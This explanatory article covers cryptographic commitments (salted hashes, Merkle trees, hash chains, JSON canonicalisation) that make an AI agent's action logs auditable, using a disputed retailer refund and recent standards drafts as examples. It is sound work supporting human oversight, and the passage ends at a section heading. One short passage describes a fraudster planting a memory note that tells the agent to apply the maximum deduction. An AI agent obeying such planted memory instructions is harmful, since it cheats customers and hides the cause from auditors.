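# Cryptographic commitments to inputs in auditable logs of AI agent actions

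## What is an input commitment, and why would an agent's log contain one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, changing a database or paying out money, and the surrounding software carries them out. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, usually keeps a log of those actions. An input commitment is a short cryptographic value in a log entry that fixes what information the model was given when it chose the action. The value does not reveal the information, but anyone who later receives the information can check it against the value and detect a change of even one character.

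### A disputed refund

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. On 3 November 2026, a customer who has returned a 600 euro coffee machine asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, where the warehouse has noted that the box came back opened. It applies a policy that deducts 20 percent for opened goods and pays 480 euros. A week later, the warehouse corrects its note from "opened" to "sealed". The customer, who is the counterparty (the other side of the transaction), disputes the deduction, and the order record now supports the complaint.

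The retailer's log records the payment's amount, time and order number, but not what the agent read about the condition of the box. Neither side can show whether the agent followed the policy based on a mistaken note or ignored a note that already said "sealed".

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault in a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. They call such an action covered but not recoverable. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, as the retailer's 20 percent rule depends on the condition of the box, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds.

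The agent's choice depended on eight inputs:

1. the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model;
2. the tool definitions, which describe the functions the agent can call, such as the one that issues a payment;
3. the model and its settings, meaning the exact version and parameters such as the amount of randomness in its output;
4. the customer's message;
5. the order record, with the warehouse's note;
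6. the refund policy;
7. a fraud score from an outside company;
8. a memory note that the agent saved during an earlier conversation with this customer.

Together they make up the consulted state: everything that stood before the model when it chose the action, policy and settings included.

The retailer could copy all eight inputs into the log. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, considered a similar way to prove a document's date, a "digital safety-deposit box" in which a service keeps a copy. They found four weaknesses: the service can read everything, long documents take more time to send and more space to store, the service may damage or lose the copy, and nothing prevents it from lying about the copy. All four apply to the refund. Full copies would spread the customer's personal data through the log and repeat a long system prompt in every entry, and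 a copy in the retailer's own database is as easy to edit as the order record was.

Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to hand over a short value computed from the document. Nobody can recover the text from that value, so the owner still has to keep the document. In their scheme, a time-stamp fails if its owner cannot produce the matching document. An input commitment also depends on someone keeping the original. If the retailer overwrites the order record and keeps no old version, there is nothing left to check against the commitment.

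### Digests and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and a small change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

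In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) also require that nobody can feasibly find a collision in a cryptographic hash function, meaning two different documents with the same digest. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible documents than digests, but a generic search for one in SHA-256 takes around 2^128 attempts. As a result, they note, "a hash value must follow its associated document in time", because nobody can make up a document afterwards to fit an existing digest. If the log contained the digest of an order record on 3 November, that version of the record existed by then.

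A commitment has to do somewhat more than a digest. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the usual definition in a study of audits of secret machine-learning models. Their example is an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and might then quietly use another on its customers. To rule that out, the company publishes a commitment to the model that the auditor examined. A commitment scheme is an algorithm

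com = Commit(m; ρ)

that takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns the commitment com. It needs two properties. *Hiding* means that com leaks nothing about m. *Binding* means that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. To open a commitment is to hand over m and ρ, so that a verifier can recompute com and compare.

A bare digest is binding, since two messages that fit it would be a collision. It is not always hiding, because it involves no random value, and anyone who can list the likely inputs can hash each of them and look for a match. The usual repair is a salt, a secret random value that the operator hashes together with the input:

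com = SHA-256(salt ‖ m)

Here ‖ means joining two strings of bytes end to end, and the salt has a fixed length so that nobody can shift the boundary between salt and message. The opening consists of the salt and the input. Binding still follows from collision resistance, but hiding requires the further assumption that SHA-256 outputs look random to anyone who lacks the salt. Writers on agent logs often use "commitment" for both salted and unsalted values. The difference doesn't matter for checking whether somebody changed an input, but it matters a good deal for determining who can learn it.

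### Signatures, chains and trees

If the retailer can rewrite the log entry, it can replace the commitment along with the order record. Operators therefore combine input commitments with older techniques that protect the log itself.

A digital signature is a tag that the signer computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature on the refund entry shows that a holder of the retailer's key signed exactly those bytes. The retailer could still sign a different version next month.

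A hash chain makes such a replacement harder. Each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 48213, its digest changes and no longer matches the one in entry 48214. Repairing 48214 breaks the match with 48215, and so on to the end of the log. The retailer holds the signing key and could rebuild the rest of the log, but an outsider who already holds the digest of a later entry could detect the change, because that digest depends on every entry before it. One such outsider is a transparency service, an append-only log run by somebody other than the operator, which returns a signed receipt for whatever the operator registers.

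A Merkle tree gathers many digests into one. For the refund, the retailer hashes each of the eight inputs with its own salt to get eight leaves, L1 to L8, then hashes the leaves in pairs, the pairs in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains:

```
                     root
              /               \
         H1234                 H5678
        /     \               /     \
      H12     H34           H56     H78
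     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4        L5  L6  L7  L8

    L5   = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ order record)
    H56  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)
```

The hashed data starts with 0x00 for a leaf and 0x01 for an inner node, so nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an input.

To show that the order record is under the root, the retailer gives the customer the record, its salt, its position in the tree and three sibling digests: L6, H78 and H1234. The customer computes L5 from the record and salt, then H56, H5678 and the root in turn, and compares the result with the root in the log. The three 32-byte siblings are the inclusion proof and take 96 bytes in total. The retailer does not reveal the other seven inputs.

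Bayer and colleagues pointed out that the proof grows slowly, since a tree with N leaves needs only about log2 N siblings. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448-byte proofs, or 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. The leaves of Zhang's tree are log entries, whereas those of the refund tree are the inputs to one action. A system can use both kinds of tree together.

With these parts, the log entry for the refund might look as follows (the values are invented and the digests shortened):

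```
{
  "entry":          48213,
  "time":           "2026-11-03T14:07:22Z",
  "operator":       "example-retailer",
  "agent":          "refund-agent 3.2",
  "action":         "send_payment",
  "order":          "71-20455",
  "amount":         "480.00 EUR",
  "input_root":     "9c41...e07b",
  "result_digest":  "41fa...77d2",
  "previous_entry": "5d0e...a913",
  "signature":      "b2f8...10c6"
}
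```

The field `input_root` is the input commitment, a single 32-byte value covering all eight inputs. `result_digest` is the digest of the payment provider's reply, `previous_entry` links the entries into a chain, and the signature covers every other field. The log without `input_root` left the dispute unresolved, but adding it lets the retailer open leaf 5 and show an order record whose note reads "opened". If the note read "sealed" on 3 November, and the software committed to it faithfully, the retailer cannot produce a version reading "opened" that gives the same root.

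### What the commitment is evidence for

People who argue about an agent's log tend to conflate the claims that nobody edited the log, that the recorded inputs are the actual ones, and that the decision was right.

Signatures and hash chains bear on whether a log is intact. An intact log can still be useless to the customer, as the retailer's original log was. Its entries can also have been false when they were written. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, observe that no security measure protects entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, since the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. An intact log can also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states the objection that a log cannot show events it never recorded.

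The input commitment concerns the second claim, that these were the inputs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that a matching digest supports only the conclusion that a particular artifact existed in a particular form by the time of the commitment and has not changed since. Authorship, authorisation, truthfulness and correctness all need other evidence. The customer's check of leaf 5 shows that this version of the order record existed when the retailer fixed the root, and that the retailer tied it to this payment. To conclude that the software gave the same bytes to the model, the customer must also trust the software that wrote the entry.

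*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a more demanding standard called "agent nonrepudiation". A system designer first states which kinds of action the log must account for, such as tool calls or messages. For each such action, the log must bind together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's place in the sequence. Nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these without a verifier detecting it and locating the altered entry. A commitment to inputs can meet part of this standard, but a commitment inside one entry cannot ensure that every designated action has an entry.

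The commitment only ensures that a reviewer is reading the documents the retailer fixed at the time. The reviewer still has to judge whether the decision was right. In the refund case, the warehouse's note was wrong on 3 November, so the agent applied the policy correctly to a false fact and the customer is still owed 120 euros. A reviewer who reads the opened order record and the policy can conclude that the warehouse was at fault and the agent was not, but could equally conclude that the policy was unfair.

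### From time-stamps to agent logs

The techniques are more than thirty years old. Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make later insertions visible. In their linking scheme, a client sends a digest to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the digest and data from the previous certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into a chain of certificates that other clients already hold. The only remaining way to cheat is to build a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. Bayer and colleagues then merged many digests into trees and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. Schneier and Kelsey used hash chains in audit logs on machines that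 an attacker might capture, such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally. They added a secret key to the machine. After every entry, the machine replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old key, so an intruder can neither read earlier entries nor forge replacements for them.

Certificate Transparency later used Merkle trees at scale, in public, append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can check that a certificate is in a log and that a newer version of the log extends the older one. Early in 2026 Zhang wrote that nobody had yet applied such logs to the actions of AI agents, and built a system that does, with a median latency below 1.3 milliseconds per action. Others followed within months. *Mandato* (2026) links its entries as Haber and Stornetta did, seals batches of them under Merkle roots, and stores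 hash commitments in place of sensitive arguments to a call, so that the operator can disclose the arguments later without keeping personal data in bulk. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of entries and anchors the log on a blockchain. These designs mainly protect the record of what an agent did. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to committing to the whole consulted state. Its proposed record has a hash for each piece of content the agent observes, and further hashes for the rule files, tool definitions and recalled memories that go into the model's context. It cites an overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained action logs, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

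### Two drafts and three words

Some designers of agent records have proposed them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet and issues them as numbered documents called RFCs. Anyone may post a proposal as an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form of working document. An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted, and it carries no endorsement. It expires within six months unless the author renews it, and according to the standard notice on its first page, it may be cited only as "work in progress". Two such drafts matter most for input commitments.

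*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026; now at revision 06, 24 November) defines the Capsule, a record of a single agent action. SCITT is an IETF architecture for transparency services. A Capsule records what the agent did and the outcome, including when a check blocked the action or a person refused it, and stores digests instead of sensitive content. The "Standards Track" label on the draft's front page indicates only the author's intention.

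*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026, revision 03, August) describes signed receipts for decisions made by a gate between an agent and its tools. Each receipt records whether the gate allowed a call. Optional fields hold a digest of the policy in force, a digest of the tool's input or output, and a Merkle root over fields that the issuer may want to disclose one at a time. The draft forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in the receipt.

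The drafts also chain records differently. Farley hashes the whole previous receipt, including its signature, so re-signing the same content with a new key visibly changes the link. Mih leaves signatures out of the Capsule's identifier, so a record keeps the same identifier when the operator changes keys.

Both authors show how strict each requirement is with words from RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for good reasons in a particular case after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option. The words have these meanings only when written in capitals.

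The Capsule draft uses MAY, SHOULD and MUST for digests related to a single payment. While the payment is only planned, its record MAY contain a digest of the request. Once the agent has sent the request but does not know the result, the record SHOULD contain that digest. A record that calls the payment confirmed MUST contain a digest of the response received, and a verifier has to treat its absence as a failure. Mih also names a field, `agent_input_digest`, for what the agent read before it chose to pay, and specifies how to compute it, but does not state whether a record has to include it.

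## Which inputs count as the state an agent consulted?

Mih never states which inputs `agent_input_digest` should cover. One retailer could compute it from the customer's message alone and another from all eight inputs, and the two records would look alike and both pass verification. Only the second would help an auditor who wants to know what the warehouse's note said, so a log format has to specify the list of inputs as well as the hash function.

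### What each input can settle

The eight inputs to the refund are either content or configuration. Content arrives with the case and differs between refunds. Configuration is what the operator set up beforehand, and it applies to many refunds.

| Input | Kind | What nobody can settle later if the log has no commitment to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | configuration | Whether the retailer told the agent to prefer the lower figure in doubtful cases |
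| Tool definitions | configuration | Whether the agent had any way to ask the warehouse to check the box |
| Model and settings | configuration | Which model made the choice, and so which one to test for the same mistake |
| Customer's message | content | Whether the customer wrote that the box was still sealed |
| Order record | content | Whether the note read "opened" or "sealed" |
| Refund policy | configuration | Whether the deduction was 20 percent on that day |
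| Fraud score | content | Whether the outside company supplied a bad score or the retailer misread a good one |
| Memory note | content | Whether something saved in an earlier conversation swayed the agent |

The model receives tool definitions as text, but they are easy to overlook because they look like code. If the payment function's description contains the instruction "enter the amount after the standard deduction", the agent may deduct 20 percent for a sealed box even when every other input is correct.

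The refund policy is configuration if the retailer pastes all of it into every request. If the agent instead searches a policy library and gets back a few paragraphs, those paragraphs depend on the case, and a commitment to the whole library does not show which paragraphs the model read.

### What the agent was allowed to do

None of the eight inputs shows whether the agent was allowed to pay out 480 euros. Suppose the retailer had let the agent pay up to 500 euros without a person's approval, but a manager lowered that limit to 300 euros at 13:50, 17 minutes before the payment. A payment gate enforces the limit, which is never part of the model's input, so even a perfect commitment to the consulted state would not cover it.

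Lars Kersten Kroehl, who builds identity infrastructure for agents, argued in July 2026 that records should commit to the state of authorisation at the time of an action, along with the identity and the decision. Kroehl made the argument in a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group preparing comments on Europe's record-keeping rules for AI. A record of who acted and what they decided does not establish that the delegation behind the action still held, Kroehl wrote, because somebody may have narrowed it, passed it on or revoked it in the meantime. Di Maio (2026) added the argument to the group's draft but left open whether such detail belongs in official guidelines or in technical standards.

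Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, explain why agents make the problem worse. In older systems for delegating access, permissions change at explicit points that the designers set in advance, whereas an agent's permissions change during the run as it makes decisions, calls on sub-agents and asks people for approval. The draft treats authorisation as a "time-evolving state" and has a separate type of record for each change in it. An auditor of the refund could replay these records up to 14:07:22 to find out which limit applied.

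*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) includes two digests in the receipt for a tool call, one of the signed permission grant that the gate consulted and one of the call's arguments. An auditor who obtains the grant and the arguments can verify both digests and recheck whether the gate should have allowed the call. Revoking a grant doesn't change its digest, so the log also needs to record the revocation status that the gate used.

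The Capsule draft records less. Its optional `authority` field holds an opaque reference to the authority behind a decision that no human made. Mih keeps the internal structure of that authority out of the record. Unless the reference contains a digest, the retailer could change what it points to.

### One request, four digests

The digest of even a single message depends on where in the system the software computes it. Suppose a filter removes card numbers from the customer's message, the agent software then builds a request to the model, and a proxy forwards that request to the company that hosts the model. The digests below are invented.

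| Capture point | The bytes at that point | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| As the customer sent it | "Order 71-20455: I sent the machine back. My card is 4111 1111 1111 1111." | `a70e...` |
| After filtering | "Order 71-20455: I sent the machine back. My card is [removed]." | `3bd2...` |
| As the agent software assembled it | A JSON request with the filtered message, the other inputs, an earlier exchange with the customer, and the model name "latest" | `f915...` |
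| As the model server received it | The same request, in which the proxy has replaced "latest" with a dated version and dropped the earlier exchange to save space | `08c6...` |

No two digests taken at different capture points match, even though nobody tampered with anything. An auditor who compares a digest from one point with a text from another will raise a false alarm, so a record has to include its capture point.

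The customer can check the first digest against their own sent mail without the retailer's help, but that digest does not show what the model read. The second digest would reveal a filter that removed too much, such as one that deleted the sentence "the seal was never broken".

At the third point, the inputs are still separate objects in the agent software's memory, so the retailer can hash each one into its own leaf, as in the tree for the refund, and open one without the others. Each agent program needs its own adapter to capture the inputs. *ReceiptOS*, a proposal for portable records of agent actions, uses such adapters to capture actions with their inputs and outputs. It has one for the coding agent Claude Code, but those for Codex CLI and Cursor are still sketches.

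The fourth digest is closest to the model. It covers the request as one block, so an auditor needs every byte of the request to check it, including the seven inputs unrelated to the warehouse. A careful operator would record both separate leaves at assembly and one digest of the finished request. A mismatch between them would then show that something changed after assembly, but an auditor would need the texts themselves to find out what.

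Kühlewind and Birkholz spread the capture points across organisations. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and each outside service records what it carried out. A shared identifier connects the records. For the refund, the payment provider's record would confirm the 480 euros independently of the retailer. But the warehouse belongs to the retailer, so no outsider would have a record of the warehouse's note.

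### Three linked hashes

Merlini, in *ERC-8299*, proposes a way to connect the customer's original message with the filtered one. The proposal is for applications on the Ethereum blockchain and carries the name WYRIWE, "What You Read Is What You Execute". It uses Ethereum's usual hash function, keccak256:

```
h1 = keccak256(message as the customer sent it)
h2 = keccak256(address of the filter's specification ‖ h1)
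h3 = keccak256(message after filtering)
```

Merlini calls the three values the raw input hash, the sanitization pipeline hash and the input hash. For the refund, the computation would go as follows.

1. The software hashes the customer's message before the filter touches it.
2. It takes the content identifier (CID) of the filter's published specification, which is an address computed from the specification's own bytes. It joins this to the first hash and hashes the two together. The result ties this filter to this message, so the retailer cannot later name a milder filter.
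3. It hashes the text that came out of the filter.

A verifier who holds the original message can recompute the first hash, fetch the specification, and recompute the second. The verifier then runs the filter on the message and compares the hash of the output with the third value.

Nobody can run a filter on a hash, so the hashes and the public specification are not enough to confirm the integrity of the input, although Merlini's first post promised they would be. When a reader asked how anyone could verify that the filter had run correctly, Merlini replied that version 1 only commits to a pipeline and a result. People can then challenge a wrong result, but proof of correct execution is left to later versions.

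Such a challenge works only if the filter is deterministic, the specification is still available, and somebody has kept the original message. Merlini leaves keeping the message to each application, on the grounds that the challenger is usually the person who sent it. That reasoning works for the customer's message but not for the order record, which the customer has never seen.

If there is no filter, a reserved identifier replaces the specification's address, and the first and third hashes must be equal. Merlini's account of this case is inconsistent. Under the formula, the second hash would still vary with each message, but the reply to the reader describes it as one fixed value. A verifier can avoid the problem by comparing the first and third hashes directly.

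The third hash covers only the sanitised user input, although Merlini presents it as proof of what the model received. That input may be nearly everything a chatbot receives when it answers one question, but it is only one of the refund agent's eight inputs. An operator could apply the same three steps to the order record or the fraud score, with a separate filter for each.

### The Capsule draft's request digest

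In the Capsule draft, `request_digest` covers different data for different actions. In a record of a payment, it covers the model-written request sent to the payment provider. In a record of type `inference_completion`, which describes a call to a model, it covers the body of the request "as received at the serving boundary", which is the fourth capture point in the table above.

The retailer would therefore need two Capsules to cover the refund, one for the model call and one for the payment. It could chain the second to the first with the relation `follows`, but Mih specifies that this relation expresses only order. To establish that the payment resulted from that model call, an auditor would have to open the model's response and find the instruction to pay 480 euros.

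A digest of the request body can also cover less than the model received. Some model services store the conversation themselves and accept an identifier for it along with the newest message, and some run web searches after the request arrives. The digest then commits to the identifier, but not to the stored conversation or the search results. If the model's host computes the digests and only reports them to the operator, Mih ranks the evidence no higher than a runtime's own claim. A later section discusses whether the model received the bytes that were hashed.

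The model's identity is no better defined. Mih twice mentions a `model_attestation` block, which records the model and its provider, and both times cites Section 5.1 of the draft, but the table of fields in that section doesn't include it. The companion draft, *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), lists the fields that an operator may hide and those that must stay visible. `request_digest` must stay visible, but neither list includes `agent_input_digest` or `model_attestation`. Implementers have to guess what these two contain, and may guess differently.

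### Inputs that change after the agent reads them

A week after the refund, the warehouse corrected its note, which changed the order record. The retailer could have committed to the record in three ways.

It could have recorded a version number, such as "order 71-20455, version 17". This takes little space, but it works only if the database keeps old versions and the retailer does not alter them. Mih rejects such references for citing other records because a name can later lead to different content, and calls a citation that can drift "worse than no citation". The Capsule draft identifies a cited record by its digest, record type and hash function, and treats any address only as a way to find the record.

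It could have stored a copy of the exact bytes that the database returned and committed to those, which answers the question in the dispute. The copy should include the query. Even an empty result should be kept, since "no earlier complaints found" may be the reason for a decision.

The third possibility is a snapshot, a commitment to the whole database or table at the time of the read. A copied result cannot show whether the query returned everything it should have. If the agent asked for the customer's orders in the last 90 days and got three, the copy proves that it saw three, but a snapshot could reveal a fourth that a faulty search left out. Snapshots of a large, busy database take a lot of storage and computing, so the copied result seems the sensible default, with the version number recorded next to it to guide investigators.

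### Long documents and shortened context

Agents rarely read all of a long document. The software divides it into passages and gives the model the few that seem relevant. Suppose the retailer's policy runs to 40 pages, and the agent receives the paragraph with the 20 percent deduction but not the one that exempts boxes damaged by the carrier. A digest of the whole policy would suggest that the agent knew about the exemption and ignored it, while digests of the passages it received would show that it never saw the exemption. The log should include those passages, along with a digest of the full document and each passage's position in it, so that a reviewer can see which parts of the policy the search left out.

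Software also shortens the conversation itself once it exceeds the amount of text a model can take in. If the software cuts off the oldest part, a commitment to the remaining text is accurate, but a commitment to the full conversation would be misleading. A summary is harder to audit. Like Merlini's filter, it involves an original, a transformation and a result, but a language model usually writes it and may write a different summary next time, so running the step again proves little.

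It is better to log the summarization as a separate action, with one commitment to the input text and another to the resulting summary. The Capsule draft's record of a model call already includes digests of the input and output. An auditor could then see that the summary left out the customer's statement that the box was sealed.

### Memory

The memory note raises the same problem over a longer time, because an earlier run of the agent wrote it. A commitment to the note on 3 November fixes its text but does not show how that text got there.

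Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMMARK*, commit to the act of writing. Memory software often has a model decide how to store a new fact: which note to update, which notes to link, or whether to write "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk". MemMark hides an owner's signal in these choices so that the owner can recognise a stolen memory store. The model proposes several acceptable options with a weight for each, and a sampler with a secret key picks one in a way that preserves the weights. For decision number t, the software then records

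cm_t = H(ctx_t ‖ H(C_t) ‖ H(π_t) ‖ ĉ_t ‖ bits_t ‖ nonce_t)

Here H is a hash function, ctx_t the context of the decision, C_t the set of options, π_t their weights and ĉ_t the option chosen. The term bits_t is the part of the hidden signal that this choice carries, and nonce_t is a value derived from the secret key and the context. At the end of a session, the software gathers the commitments into a Merkle tree and signs the root, which it stores with the identifiers of the agent, user and session.

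In tests with two memory systems and three language models, the owner could recover the full 40-bit signal from the final memory store alone. Answers based on the marked memory kept 99.6 percent of the original score on a standard test. Those results are about recognizing stolen memory, but the formula is also relevant to audits because it commits to the rejected options as well as the chosen one. A reviewer who opened the commitment could see if the refund agent had stored "customer accepts deductions" when "customer accepted one deduction in March" was also available.

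MemMark does not cover reading, so its commitments cannot show that the model was given the note when the agent paid the refund. The retailer would still need a leaf for the note in the refund's log entry. With that leaf and MemMark's commitments, an auditor could match the text that the model read in November with the decision that stored it. MemMark also requires the model to propose alternatives when the agent writes to memory, so an operator cannot add it as a passive logger.

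### Configuration epochs

The system prompt, tool definitions and settings may stay the same for thousands of refunds. Mih lets an operator divide the log into configuration epochs instead of describing them in every record. An epoch is an unbroken run of records made under the same model version, policy rules version and software variant. Every record can carry an `epoch_id`. When the configuration changes, the operator should write a boundary record with the new identifier, linked to the last record of the old epoch.

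If the retailer raised its deduction from 15 to 20 percent on 1 November, it would open a new epoch that day. An auditor could inspect the configuration once and then select all refunds with that epoch's identifier. This mostly saves the auditor work, because even without epochs a digest of the system prompt would take only 32 bytes per entry.

To protect the scheme, an operator must not use the same identifier before and after a change, or add identifiers to old records. The operator makes up the identifier, so it fixes the configuration only if the boundary record contains digests of the configuration. Most of this is optional, because the boundary record is a SHOULD, the `model_attestation` block in it is only recommended, and a digest describing what changed is a MAY. That last digest must cover at least the old epoch's identifier, the new model and the new policy version, but it need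 not cover the system prompt or the tool definitions. A verifier reports a record with the wrong epoch but does not reject it.

Epochs also work only if the operator knows when its configuration changes, and the host of a model may update the version behind the name "latest" without notice. Frequent changes are a problem too, since a retailer that tests two system prompts on alternate customers would open a new epoch with every refund. In both cases, it is safer to include a digest of the actual configuration in each entry.

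### Everything the model saw, or only the evidence

Sirkkavaara would commit to only part of the consulted state. A Vaara receipt binds a decision to the evidence it was based on and need not include the rest of the agent's context. This makes the receipts smaller, leaves the operator less to keep, and spares reviewers from searching a long system prompt for the line that mattered.

This works well for the decisions of a gate, which are the ones Sirkkavaara mainly has in mind. A gate is an ordinary program that takes a grant, a policy and the arguments of a call, and returns a verdict. Its designer can list everything the verdict depends on, but nobody can do the same for a language model's choice. Any sentence in the model's context may have affected the choice, and the model's own explanation may leave out the sentence that did.

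Suppose a fraudster had used an earlier conversation to plant a memory note that read "apply the maximum deduction to this customer". If the retailer had committed only to the order record and the policy, its log would show an ordinary 20 percent deduction for an opened box. If the retailer had since deleted the note, nobody could discover its influence. The operator has to choose the evidence before anyone knows what the dispute will be about, and also has the most to lose from a bad choice. These seem good reasons to commit to every input to a model's decisions.

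Even a commitment to "everything" an agent consulted needs a defined boundary. Sirkkavaara's receipts can include a signed statement of what the gate could observe, with a digest of the list of available tools and a notice that calls made by other routes are not observed. An input commitment could similarly state where it captures inputs and name known gaps, such as a search that the model's host runs itself. Some data should also be left out. Mih bars credentials and end-user identifiers from a Capsule, even as digests, because people can guess short identifiers from their digests. It is unclear whether a digest of a long request that contains a customer number would break that rule.

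The broad scope mainly adds storage for the originals, since a Merkle root takes 32 bytes whether it covers two inputs or eight. A record can also identify the narrow list within the broad one. In the Capsule draft, a record can report each automatic check on an action, with a digest of the evidence that the check evaluated. The retailer could commit to all eight inputs under the root and also record a check that the deduction matched the policy, naming the order record and the policy as evidence. A reviewer would start with those two documents and could ask for the memory note if the documents did not explain the result.

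## How are inputs turned into a digest that others can recompute?

SHA-256 works on bytes, so the retailer's software has to turn each of the eight inputs into bytes before it can hash them. Anyone who checks the digest later has to arrive at exactly the same bytes. Suppose the database gave the agent the order record on 3 November in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"order":"71-20455","price":600.00,"currency":"\u20ac","warehouse":{"box":"opened"}}
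```

In December, an auditor asks for the record and receives this copy from the retailer's archive:

```
{
  "currency": "€",
  "order": "71-20455",
  "price": 600,
  "warehouse": { "box": "opened" }
}
```

A program that reads JSON finds the same fields and values in both texts. But the texts differ in field order, spacing, and how they write the price and the euro sign, so their digests are unrelated. The auditor cannot tell this harmless mismatch from tampering.

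### A canonical form for JSON

The usual remedy is canonicalisation, which means that both sides rewrite the data in one agreed form before hashing it. Rundgren (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme*, defines the form that both Mih and Farley use. It is known as JCS or RFC 8785, and its status is informational, so it is not an internet standard. The main rules are:

- Remove all whitespace outside strings.
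- Sort the field names in every object, including nested ones, but leave the order of lists alone.
- Write numbers as JavaScript would, so that 600.00, 600 and 6e2 all become 600.
- Write characters in strings directly instead of as codes, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters.
- Encode the result in UTF-8.

Both versions of the order record then become the same line:

```
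{"currency":"€","order":"71-20455","price":600,"warehouse":{"box":"opened"}}
```

The software needs this line only for the hash. The retailer can store and send the record in any layout it likes.

According to the Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, programmers break the sorting rule most often. JCS sorts field names by UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit pieces in which JavaScript stores text, while Python by default sorts them by the number Unicode assigns to each character. The two orders agree for English field names but can differ when a name contains an emoji, which takes two code units. A faulty program may therefore pass every ordinary test but fail on an unusual record.

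JCS also leaves some differences for its users to normalize. It does not normalize Unicode, so "Müller" has one digest when "ü" is a single character and another when it is a "u" followed by a combining accent. Two strings for the same moment, such as "14:07:22Z" and "14:07:22.000Z", also have different digests. If a database returns a customer's orders in a different sequence, the list has a new digest even though the orders themselves are unchanged.

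Large integers cause a worse problem because JavaScript stores numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format that cannot represent every integer above 2^53. A program that reads the order number 9007199254740993 as a double gets 9007199254740992. Two orders that differ only in these numbers then have the same canonical form and therefore the same SHA-256 digest.

A record can contain the same field twice, as in `{"box":"opened","box":"sealed"}`. JCS accepts only a restricted form of JSON that forbids this, but many parsers silently drop one of the two fields before canonicalisation. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), an Internet-Draft on hashing structured records, therefore describes a checker that reads the raw text and keeps duplicates.

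### The rule in the Capsule draft

In the Capsule draft, Mih builds on JCS with a single formula for digests of inputs, outputs and evidence:

digest = lowercase_hex(SHA-256(UTF8(JCS(value))))

The clauses around the formula each prevent a particular failure.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The digest covers the entire JSON value | The operator hashes only the fields that suit it |
| No program may filter out field names at any depth | A nested field disappears before hashing, and nobody notices |
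| Nulls, empty lists and empty objects stay in | A search that found nothing looks the same as a search that nobody recorded |
| No floating-point numbers, and very large integers become strings | Two programs read the same number differently, or two numbers become one |
| At most 128 levels of nesting | One verifier accepts a record that another rejects as too deep |
| The verifier checks the declared format and canonicalisation method first | The verifier guesses the method and reports tampering that never happened |

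The ban on filtering prevents an easy mistake. JavaScript's standard function for writing JSON accepts a list of field names to include, and programmers often pass it a sorted list of the record's top-level names to get a fixed order. But the function applies that list at every depth. The order record's top-level names are `currency`, `order`, `price` and `warehouse`, so the function drops the nested field `box` and writes `"warehouse":{}`. A record with `box` set to "opened" then has the same digest as one with `box` set to "sealed", so the commitment doesn't cover whether the box was opened, which is the one fact in dispute.

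Mih now bans floating-point numbers only because two parsers can turn the same text into different doubles. In July 2026, Mih and Sokolov wrote incorrectly that JCS leaves 1.0 and 1.00 as different texts. They corrected this in the September revision, since JCS writes each double in exactly one way. Mih requires exact decimal strings for amounts of money. The strings "600" and "600.00" have different digests, so the retailer also has to fix the number of decimal places.

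The ban on floating-point numbers conflicts with the draft's rule that the `request_digest` for a model call covers the request body as received. Such bodies often contain a floating-point setting like `"temperature": 0.7`, which controls randomness. If the retailer hashes the body unchanged, it breaks the ban, but if it first changes 0.7 to the string "0.7", the digest no longer covers the body as received. The digest rule does not provide a conversion for this case.

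The formula also doesn't specify how to combine several inputs into one value. One retailer might put the eight inputs in a list, while another might put them in an object with a name for each. Both could follow the rule exactly and get different digests from identical inputs. Mih and Sokolov include two test cases for this problem, in which the same fields produce different bytes when they are named or nested differently. A standard for input commitments would also need to specify the field names and their arrangement.

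### Hashing the bytes as they are

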